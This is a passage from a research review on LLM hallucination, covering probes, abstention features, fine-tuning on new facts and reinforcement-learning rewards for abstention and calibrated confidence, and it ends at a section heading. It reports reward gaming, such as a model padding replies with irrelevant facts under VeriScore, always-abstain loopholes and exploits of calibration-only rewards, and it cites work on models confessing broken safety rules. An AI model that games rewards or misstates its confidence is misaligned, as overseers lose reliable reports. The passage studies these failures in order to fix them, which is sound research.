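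In one example, researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The researchers paired each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. The model's output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs. Its replies when asked whether each answer was true did so in five, and a probe did so in all eight.

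On average, the probes ranked 40% more pairs correctly than the best measure based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is the best evidence against the conjecture, because it shows that output probabilities understate what a model has learned. But choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates by hand, accuracy rose to 32.0%, but a developer can't do that without knowing the answer.

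Ranking answers to one question is also easier than deciding whether to abstain, which requires comparing answers to different questions. The probe put "Volvo Buses" first with a score of only 0.465. A wrong answer to another question could easily score higher, so a threshold high enough to reject that answer would also reject "Volvo Buses".

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) extended this research to frontier models, whose internal activity outsiders can't read. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the missing words or answer a question about them. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer each of four ordinary questions about it correctly more than half the time. Two of these questions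 reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis first played.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33% of them. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. A model that abstained whenever direct recall failed would therefore give up many answers it could have reached by reasoning.

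The facts all came from Wikipedia, which developers include in their training data, so the result doesn't cover private people's birthdays or other facts that a model has rarely or never encountered. It also doesn't show that a model can recognize when its recall has failed. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which reasoning led models to hallucinate more and abstain less. Both findings can be true, because reasoning may lead a model to give more right answers and also more wrong ones.

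### Errors that resemble knowledge

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a factual question. One group of internal features leads the model to reply that it can't answer, and this group is active by default. When a question contains a familiar name, other features suppress that group and the model answers. The model declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays. When the researchers switched on the features for familiar names, it replied that Batkin plays chess.

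The model therefore has a working signal for when to abstain, but the signal tracks whether a name is familiar, not whether the model knows the fact in question. When a name is familiar enough to suppress the default of abstaining but the model lacks the relevant detail, it tends to invent one.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how much this matters for detection. They had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The answer "Chicago" is wrong but comes from a real association, since Obama lived there. If the model gives "Portland" as the birthplace of an obscure person, it has no such association.

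To separate these cases, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

| LLaMA-3-8B | Share of errors | AUROC of probes | Refused after training on that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
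| Unassociated errors | 84% | 0.91–0.93 | 82% |
| Associated errors | 16% | 0.58–0.69 | 33% |

Probes caught most errors about people the model had no information on, but they could barely distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Output probabilities did even worse on these, with an AUROC of 0.49. This seems to be because the model retrieves "Chicago" in much the same way whether the question is where Obama studied or where he was born.

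Training the model to refuse had similar limits. After the researchers trained it to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. At those rates, the training would have removed about 73% of the model's errors on the full set of sentences. But the model also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

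Associated errors matter more for popular subjects, which users presumably ask about often. They made up about 29% of errors about the people and things with the most Wikipedia readers. As models learn more facts, there may be fewer subjects they know nothing about, so a larger share of their remaining errors could be hard to detect. But Cheang and colleagues tested only two small open models, and didn't test whether larger ones form fewer false associations.

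Models sometimes make errors with high confidence even on questions they can answer. For *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues selected questions that models consistently answered correctly, then added a harmless-looking introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students are taking a test, and the text contains spelling mistakes and advises guessing rather than leaving a blank. The models then got some of the questions wrong.

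Even with the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from these errors, 10 to 40% of the errors were above it. The researchers also checked whether the confident errors were just noise by comparing those produced with each of the two introductions. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27%, against 4% expected by chance. Moving from Gemma 2 9B to the 27B version didn't reduce the problem.

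Simhi and colleagues chose prompts that cause errors, so their percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), proposes sorting hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is, since each combination may need a different remedy. For example, giving a model more facts won't fix an error about something it has already learned, and a confidence threshold won't catch an error it makes with certainty.

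Yona and colleagues also cite a study by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), which trained models to confess when they had intentionally broken safety rules. The training worked, but it did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn to report errors that it doesn't represent internally. This explanation is plausible for the Chicago kind of error but less convincing for the Portland kind. Probes found a clear signal for the Portland kind, so the training may not have taught the models to use it.

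### What post-training does to the signal

Simhi and colleagues found that smaller models can also become less well calibrated in post-training, as GPT-4 did after reinforcement learning. With the school-project introduction, the original Mistral model assigned a probability of 0.5 or higher to about 20% of its wrong answers. The version trained to follow instructions assigned 0.9 or higher to about 20% of its wrong answers.

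If post-training causes part of the problem, that part isn't built into language models, and developers might be able to avoid it. Yona and colleagues accept this, and their open research problems include finding training methods that preserve the uncertainty a model had before post-training.

But a model can lose calibration without losing discrimination. If post-training raised all the probabilities without changing their order, the AUROC would stay the same, and a developer could compensate by raising the threshold. The Mistral figures show that confidence in wrong answers rose, but not how much harder those answers became to separate from right ones.

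### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose that a model that can't identify its errors should at least express its uncertainty. In their example, a model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers, and about 60% of them are right. If it can only answer or abstain, it must either state the wrong 40% as fact or withhold the correct 60%. It could instead give all the answers with a phrase such as "I think, but I'm not sure". Yona and colleagues call this faithful uncertainty when the wording matches the model's confidence in that answer.

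To measure it, they compare two numbers. The model's internal confidence in a claim is the share of its repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. The decisiveness of the wording is the probability that a reader would give the claim on the basis of the wording alone, and in practice a language model estimates it. For a response with several claims,

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

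Suppose a model states that a bridge opened in 1931, but four out of ten repeated answers give another year, so its confidence is 0.6. If it writes "The bridge opened in 1931", a reader might take this as 95% certain, so the faithfulness is 1 − (0.95 − 0.6) = 0.65. If it writes "It was probably 1931, though I could be wrong" and a reader takes this as 60% certain, the faithfulness is 1.

This calculation doesn't depend on when the bridge actually opened, so a developer can measure and train faithfulness on questions whose answers nobody has checked. The model only needs some way to detect how much its own answers would vary, not a general internal signal of truth.

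Such a signal seems to exist. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) found that probes could predict from a model's internal activity whether its answers would vary in meaning, even before it had written anything. On unfamiliar tasks, these probes also predicted hallucinations better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. A model might therefore learn to hedge without having to answer each question ten times.

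However, released models hedge poorly. Yona and colleagues use a version of the faithfulness score that weights all confidence levels equally, so a model can't score well just because most of its answers are consistent. A model gets 0.5 if its wording is unrelated to its confidence, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Training models to do better is difficult because the right amount of hedging depends on what each model knows. If a developer trains a model on a fixed example in which the reply is "I don't know", but the model can answer the question, it learns to express doubt it doesn't have. As the model gains or loses knowledge during training, more of the examples become wrong. A model might also learn shortcuts, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, and a test of its wording alone might not reveal this. Rewarding accurate stated confidence, which the next section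 covers, is one way to avoid relying on fixed examples.

Faithful uncertainty also can't correct a model's consistent errors. In the Volvo example, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, so a faithful answer would be that the manufacturer is probably BMW. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its internal confidence is 1, and the score rewards it for stating that answer as fact. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can fix them. The associated errors that Cheang and colleagues found are probably honest mistakes, as are many of the errors that Simhi and colleagues found.

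### Whether hedging reduces hallucination or redefines it

One objection is that the proposal removes hallucinations by redefining them. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, the model could state its 41 most confident answers plainly and hedge the other 59 instead of abstaining.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 36 | 5 |
| Hedged | 39 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 |

The model still makes 25 false statements, as many as when it answered everything, so its score on a benchmark that ignores hedges wouldn't change. But if a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact, the number of hallucinations falls from 25 to 5.

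The hedges carry information, so that reduction is more than a matter of definition. A reader who can't tolerate errors can treat the hedged answers as abstentions. One who can check a date or test a line of code gets 39 more right answers, mixed with 20 wrong ones. Users don't have this choice when the model abstains. The benefit depends on whether people notice the hedges and rely less on those answers.

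The objection does succeed against the stronger claim by Yona and colleagues that the tradeoff "dissolves" once a model can express uncertainty. The model in the table can limit its unhedged errors to 5 only by also hedging 39 (52%) of its right answers. A hedged right answer is more useful than silence but less useful than a plain one, particularly to a user who can't check it. Hedging therefore reduces the harm from a model's weak ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but doesn't improve that ability. A better confidence signal would still let the model state more right answers plainly.

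Under the new definition, a model could also avoid every confident error by adding "I may be wrong" to all its answers. The faithfulness score penalizes this. If the model would give the same answer every time but its wording suggests a 50% chance that the answer is right, that answer scores only 0.5.

Yona and colleagues also address the objection that users find constant hedging annoying. They suggest hedging only the doubtful part of an answer, such as one date in a biography, and not hedging in fiction. Some critics expect better probes to find a general signal of truth. Yona and colleagues think the search is worthwhile but doubt that such a signal covers every obscure fact. The experiments with small models give some support to both sides, since probes found a strong signal where a model had no relevant knowledge and a weak one where it had learned a misleading association.

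## Whether different training rewards cut hallucination without loss of skill

If models guess because training rewards guessing, changing the reward should change their behavior even when the architecture and pretraining stay the same. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model in different ways and comparing their errors and other skills. Most of these experiments used small open models, but they isolate the effect of training, which comparisons between commercial releases can't do.

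### New facts in fine-tuning

Post-training often starts with fine-tuning on example questions and answers. Some answers contain facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining, and a common theory was that imitating these answers teaches the model to state things it hasn't learned.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked it each question many times and labeled a fact "unknown" if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, it got more of the test questions wrong. A simple formula fitted the results well:

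accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned to answer. If half of the training facts are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

The damage was worst when all the training facts were unknown. After long training, the model correctly answered only 56% of the test questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning, compared with 96% when training stopped early. Early stopping therefore avoids most of the harm, as does removing the unknown facts from the training set.

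Sometimes, however, developers want a model to learn new facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for a way to do this without damaging old ones. They define a hallucination more narrowly than this report does, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. These are their results for Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model:

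| Fine-tuning method | New facts learned | Old facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none | 96% |
| Known and new facts | 95% | 78% |
| Known and new facts, changing only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | about 94% | 91% |

Self-distillation saves a copy of the model after a short first round of training on known facts. As the model then learns the new facts, training penalizes it whenever its output probabilities drift from those of the saved copy.

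The method also worked on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and replies. Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on old facts by 7.4 percentage points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation. The self-distilled model also scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval, which tests replies to users' requests, so it showed no loss of the skills that test measures.

Kaplan and colleagues then examined why new facts do damage. They taught the model invented facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and about places with random codes for names. The realistic names made it forget facts about real places, but the codes did almost no harm, even with a million new facts. This counts against the common theory that the damage comes from training a model to state things it didn't know, because both kinds of fact do that. The damage seems to come from new facts interfering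 with similar ones already stored in the model.

### Rewards that pay only for right answers

Reinforcement learning has a different effect, which fits the incentive account much better. To train a model to reason, developers usually give it problems with known answers and reward it only when its final answer is right. "I don't know" gets no more reward than a wrong answer, so the training does not encourage the model to keep saying it.

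In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) finetuned four open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They tested the models on problems that can't be solved, for example because a necessary number is missing, with a prompt telling them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On one set of these problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% after.

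In one example, consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 are on a blackboard, someone erases one, and the solver has to work out which. If the problem doesn't say that the numbers start from 1, it has infinitely many solutions. A model with ordinary training made an unsupported assumption about how many numbers there were and answered 37.

The effect also appears in other models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets, including questions with false premises and questions that nobody can answer. Reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train such models. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) reported that both models hallucinated more than o1, an earlier reasoning model, on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people. The three models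 differ in more than their rewards, so this comparison doesn't show that the rewards caused the increase.

The tendency to answer can also spread to tasks outside the training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes experiments by Yin and colleagues in which a model should decline because it lacks a tool it needs, such as a program to look something up. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with no tools involved, made models more likely to act as if they had the missing tool. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail to abstain even when they register internally that a problem is unsolvable.

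Song and colleagues found a cheap remedy. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary training | With 10% unsolvable | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | With 10% unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unsolvable mathematics | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
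| Correct on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| Correct on MATH-500 (harder problems) | 72% | 72% | 43% | 40% |
| Correct on AMC 2023 (competition) | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

Training on mathematics alone taught the models to abstain on factual questions, but it also made them worse at mathematics. The decline grew with the share of unsolvable problems in the training set. When these made up half of the set, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

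This training teaches models to recognize unanswerable questions, which is a narrower skill than knowing when to guess. "I don't know" still earned no reward on a solvable problem, so the training gave the models no incentive to abstain when a problem was solvable but too hard for them. The factual questions were like "where are all aliens located?", which a model can recognize as unanswerable without estimating its own knowledge. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the models also began to decline ordinary factual questions they could have answered.

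### Three-way rewards

A more direct approach is to score every answer under a rule that treats errors and abstentions differently. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the simplest such rule:

reward = 1 if correct, 0 for "I don't know", −1 if wrong

This corresponds to a penalty of 1 in the threshold rule, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies with a two-way reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

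Both versions used a training method called GRPO, in which the model answers the same question several times and learns to favor the answers with above-average rewards. Suppose one attempt is "I don't know" and another is wrong. The two-way reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from the difference. The three-way reward makes "I don't know" more likely, but if right answers outnumber wrong ones among the attempts, abstaining earns less than average and becomes less likely. Whether training encourages abstaining on a question therefore depends on how well the model currently does on it.

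Wei and colleagues trained two small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the models' average results when they had to answer from memory. The abstention figures are calculated from the other two figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −20.9 |
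| two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | −26.7 |
| three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | −38.7 |
| two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | −42.0 |
| three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 5.7 |

This is strong evidence for the incentive account. With the same design, pretraining and questions, changing the reward cut Llama's wrong answers by two thirds. The two-way reward raised accuracy by a few points, but it almost eliminated abstention and increased errors.

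The three-way reward's measured effect on accuracy depends on the baseline. Llama trained with this reward gave about one fewer correct answer per hundred questions than the original model, but nearly six fewer than the copy trained for accuracy. When the models could consult retrieved documents, Llama gave 37.7% correct answers before training, 44.4% with the three-way reward and 52.2% with the two-way reward. A developer could therefore report the 44.4% as an improvement over the original model or as a loss relative to the two-way reward.

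The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining, which changes how sure a model should be before it answers. These results are for Llama on CRAG, with documents. The thresholds and accuracies are calculated from the reported figures.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
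| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The rows suggest a tradeoff between reducing errors and keeping correct answers. Per hundred questions, the second row has 7.5 fewer errors than the first and loses about one correct answer. The third has only 3.6 fewer errors than the second and loses six more correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the size of the abstention reward controls this tradeoff, and that moderate rewards harm larger models' performance less.

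Wei and colleagues checked for side effects by testing the Llama models on GSM8K, although the models' training had included no mathematics. With the three-way reward, accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%, and wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

The gains on factual questions were smaller in a larger model. In Llama 3.3 70B, the three-way reward reduced wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0% on average, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. Before this training, the 70B model already made far fewer errors than the small models, so there were fewer to remove.

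### Rewards for honest confidence

A three-way reward builds one level of caution into a model. A model rewarded for stating its confidence accurately always gives an answer and a confidence score, so users can set their own level of caution by ignoring answers that score below a threshold they choose.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, called their version RLCR. If q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

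reward = c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards being right. The second, known as the Brier score, penalizes the gap between the stated confidence and the result.

Honesty pays best under this rule. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. With probability p the model gets 1 − (1 − q)², and otherwise it gets −q², so its average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

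The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability and lowers the reward otherwise. A model that states the true probability p gets an average reward of p², so it also maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened, and 1931 has a 60% chance of being right and 1928 a 30% chance.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Average reward |
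|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 1931 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 1931 | 30% | 0.27 |
| 1928 | 30% | 0.09 |
| "Banana" | 0% | 0 |

The last row shows why the reward needs both terms. With the Brier penalty alone, answering "banana" with 0% confidence would score a perfect 0, while answering 1931 with an honest 60% would average −0.24. Damani and colleagues point out that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could be exploited in this way.

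Some other confidence penalties fail even when combined with a reward for correctness. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would again do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. They then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

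| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.54 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.68 |

After training for accuracy alone, the model's stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made it usable for this, and accuracy fell by only about one point on HotpotQA and did not fall on the other datasets. RLCR also cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on HotpotQA from 37 percentage points to 3, but the gap on the other datasets was still 21 points.

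With training on mathematics instead, accuracy was again almost the same with either reward, at 72.7% and 72.9%. A variant that first imitated 500 written examples of how to analyze uncertainty had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the accuracy-trained model. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation stage made the model forget things. If so, the examples caused most of the loss, not the confidence reward, because the version trained without the examples scored 50.9%.

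*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that improving accuracy and improving calibration can require conflicting changes to a model's weights. It reports that handling the two separately in training improved calibration with no loss of reasoning performance.

The confidence reward can be derived from the threshold rule. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) supposed that a user applies a threshold to the stated confidence, averaged the reward over all possible thresholds, and arrived at the same formula. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) generalizes this and proves that a family of such averages is "non-hackable" if every threshold gets some weight.

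Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics. They measured how much the option to abstain improved a model's ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard problems, the ratio grew by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5, assuming the paper uses natural logarithms. The small model therefore made better use of abstention, but it didn't necessarily solve more problems.

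They also report that the skill transferred to SimpleQA, where the model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a 4B model gets few SimpleQA questions right and could be well calibrated just by reporting low confidence in every answer.

### Rewards checked against documents

The rewards so far need questions with short, known answers, but people also ask chatbots for biographies, explanations and advice. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained models on real users' requests of this kind and had a second model compare each reply with web pages about the subject:

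reward = 1 if nothing in the reply contradicts the pages, 0 otherwise

A single error makes the whole reply worth nothing. This experiment has the broadest check for side effects, with ten tests of other abilities. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in long replies | 61.9% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 27.6% |
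| PopQA accuracy when told to guess | 20.2% | 20.6% |
| GPQA (science) accuracy when told to guess | 48.2% | 48.8% |
| Mathematics: GSM8K | 92.8% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics: Minerva | 80.7% | 82.3% |
| Coding: HumanEval | 83.5% | 86.1% |
| Coding: MBPP | 67.4% | 67.6% |
| Following instructions: IFEval | 87.2% | 85.2% |
| Quality of replies: AlpacaEval | 54.7% | 53.9% |

Performance in mathematics and coding didn't decline, and the instruction and chat scores fell by one or two points. The model did as well as before when it had to guess, so it had kept its factual knowledge. When it was free to abstain, it gave about 2 fewer correct answers per hundred PopQA questions and 44 fewer wrong ones. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). A smaller version, Qwen3-4B, had similar reductions in errors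 and lost half a point on average across the ten tests.

There is reason to be cautious about the lack of side effects, because the researchers used the skill tests both to control the training and to judge it. They stopped training if the score on any test fell by more than 10%. This rules out a large loss in the final model, but the rule alone doesn't explain why most of the measured changes were far smaller than it allowed.

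The reward also has a loophole, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so always earns the full point. A model optimized only for this reward would never answer. To prevent this, the training objective includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior. When Chen and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative replies. A stronger penalty stopped this. The balance between errors and usefulness therefore depends on how developers tune the penalty as well as on the reward formula.

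Reward gaming got worse when the model could earn partial credit. The researchers trained another copy of the 8B model with VeriScore, which rewards the percentage of claims that the documents support. It learned to add true but irrelevant facts and to replace details with vague statements. Its rate of false claims fell to 40.6%, nearly as much as with the all-or-nothing reward, but its AlpacaEval score dropped from 54.7% to 42.2%. A third copy, rewarded for general quality as judged by a language model, made slightly more false claims than before training, so a reward can work against accuracy even when it isn't a simple test score.

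### A penalty stated in the prompt

With a three-way reward, a developer has to train a new model for each penalty. A single model would be more useful if it could follow whatever penalty or confidence target the user states, as Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics require.

Early attempts failed. Wu and colleagues put a different target in each training prompt and set the penalty for errors to match, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the target. It even abstained too much when told that errors carried no penalty. They concluded that training on many targets at once was too noisy. *Honesty over Accuracy* suggests instead that a single model has too little capacity to satisfy every preference.

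*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) finds a simpler explanation in the arithmetic of GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a question are wrong and the other half are "I don't know".

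| | Penalty 1 (target 50%) | Penalty 9 (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards: wrong, abstained | −1, 0 | −9, 0 |
| After subtracting the average | −0.5, +0.5 | −4.5, +4.5 |
| After also dividing by the standard deviation | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |

After the division, a 1-point penalty for an error gives the model the same training signal as a 9-point penalty. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the model had little chance to learn that the targets differed.

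He and colleagues removed the division. A few high targets could then dominate the training, because the penalty for a target of p is p/(1 − p), which reaches 99 at a target of 99%. They therefore multiplied all rewards for a given target by (1 − p)ᵇ and raised b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. This changes how strongly each target affects the weights but leaves the best decision the same, since it scales the rewards for right answers, errors and abstentions equally.

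Unlike the old method, the new one worked. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and HotpotQA and tested it on eight benchmarks. When the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 68% to 81%. According to He and colleagues, the model largely matched the general abilities of a copy trained only for accuracy, and the same was true of a 30B model.

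So the earlier failure came from a detail of the training method, not from a limit on what one model can learn. But the new model still isn't cautious enough at high targets. When a user asks for 90% accuracy, only 81% of its answers are right. Abstaining more often also means giving fewer correct answers. If the averages hold across all the questions, moving from the lowest target to the highest cuts errors from about 26 to 10 per hundred questions, but it also cuts correct answers from about 55 to 41.

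### When abstention takes over

Training a model to admit ignorance can make it abstain on questions it could previously answer. Wei and colleagues compared their reward with R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to imitate "I don't know" responses to questions it failed in all 256 attempts. A Llama model trained this way on CRAG abstained on 91% of GSM8K problems and got only 2% right, although the original model had solved 83%.

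Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way if the grader is poor. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with simple matching rules, the trained model abstained on nearly every question and, according to the reported scores, got none right. Simple rules can mark a correct answer as wrong because of its wording, so the model may have learned that answering brought less reward than abstaining.

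This kind of collapse is hard to reverse. If every attempt at a question is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and none is above average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The title of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) refers to this problem and to a failure of the KL anchor, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which should prevent such a collapse.

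Researchers have begun to add safeguards against excessive abstention. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, sets the reward for abstaining at one minus the model's estimated chance of answering that question correctly, so abstaining on an easy question earns very little. The method reduces the reward further if the model starts to abstain too often overall.

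### Whether these rewards move the curve

A model may make fewer errors because it has become better at recognizing them, or only because it declines to answer more often. The experiments suggest that reward training mainly teaches models to act on a signal of likely error that they already had.

When Llama answered from memory, the copy trained with the three-way reward gave 84% as many correct answers as the accuracy-trained copy and made 68% fewer errors. Abstaining on random questions instead would have kept only about half of the correct answers, so the model was clearly selective about which questions it answered. But a developer might have achieved something similar by filtering the accuracy-trained copy's answers with a confidence score.

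If the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a filter using that score would need an estimated AUROC of 0.85 to match the three-way reward in this case. The other three comparisons in *TruthRL*, with Qwen and with retrieved documents, give 0.82 or 0.83. The same calculation for Chen and colleagues' 8B model gives 0.86 on PopQA and 0.79 on GPQA.

These figures are all close to the 0.70 to 0.85 range that Yona and colleagues found for existing confidence signals, and well below the 0.95 at which they estimate that the loss of correct answers becomes small. The calculation is rough because the trained copies may differ in what they know, but it suggests that the new rewards brought the models close to the best use of their existing signals and not beyond it.

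The results for RLCR are mixed. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, while the accuracy-trained model's output probabilities reached 0.72 without any special training. The RLCR model had therefore learned to state a signal that developers could already extract. But on the six other datasets, RLCR reached 0.68, compared with 0.60 for output probabilities and at most 0.60 for separate classifiers trained to detect errors. That looks like a real shift of the curve on unfamiliar subjects, although 0.68 is still a weak signal.

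The distinction matters less to chatbot users, who can't see the model's output probabilities or attach a filter. For them, a model that acts on its own signal is an improvement even if it knows no more and is no better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. But the distinction does affect how far such training can go. If training only exposes an existing signal, the gains will level off once models use that signal fully.

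### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies tests the largest models with a full set of measurements. A decisive experiment would start from one pretrained model as large as those that leading companies release. Researchers would train several copies on the same questions with the same amount of computation, changing only the reward. One copy would earn points only for right answers, another would follow the three-way rule, and a third would also earn points for accurate confidence. Researchers would include long replies and code as well as short facts in the training, and repeat it several times to rule out chance.

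They would then test all the copies on subjects that were not in the training. They would make every copy answer every question to check whether the new rewards had reduced its knowledge. They would also trace each copy's whole tradeoff curve, using the best available outside filter, such as repeated sampling or a probe, for the accuracy-trained copy. Otherwise, the new rewards might look better only because the baseline was unfiltered. Separate tests of proofs, programming and instruction following would show any side effects, as long as nobody used those tests to decide when to stop training.

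If the incentive account is right, the copies trained with new rewards should match the accuracy-trained copy on knowledge and other skills while making far fewer errors. If their curves also rose well above the filtered baseline and kept rising with more training, better training could remove much of the tradeoff itself. If all the curves met at an AUROC of about 0.85 whatever the reward, Yona and colleagues' conjecture would be much better supported, and rewards would only determine where on the curve a model operates. Questions where a model has learned a misleading association, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, would be the most informative, because existing confidence signals are worst at detecting these errors.

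## Whether released models show a fixed tradeoff

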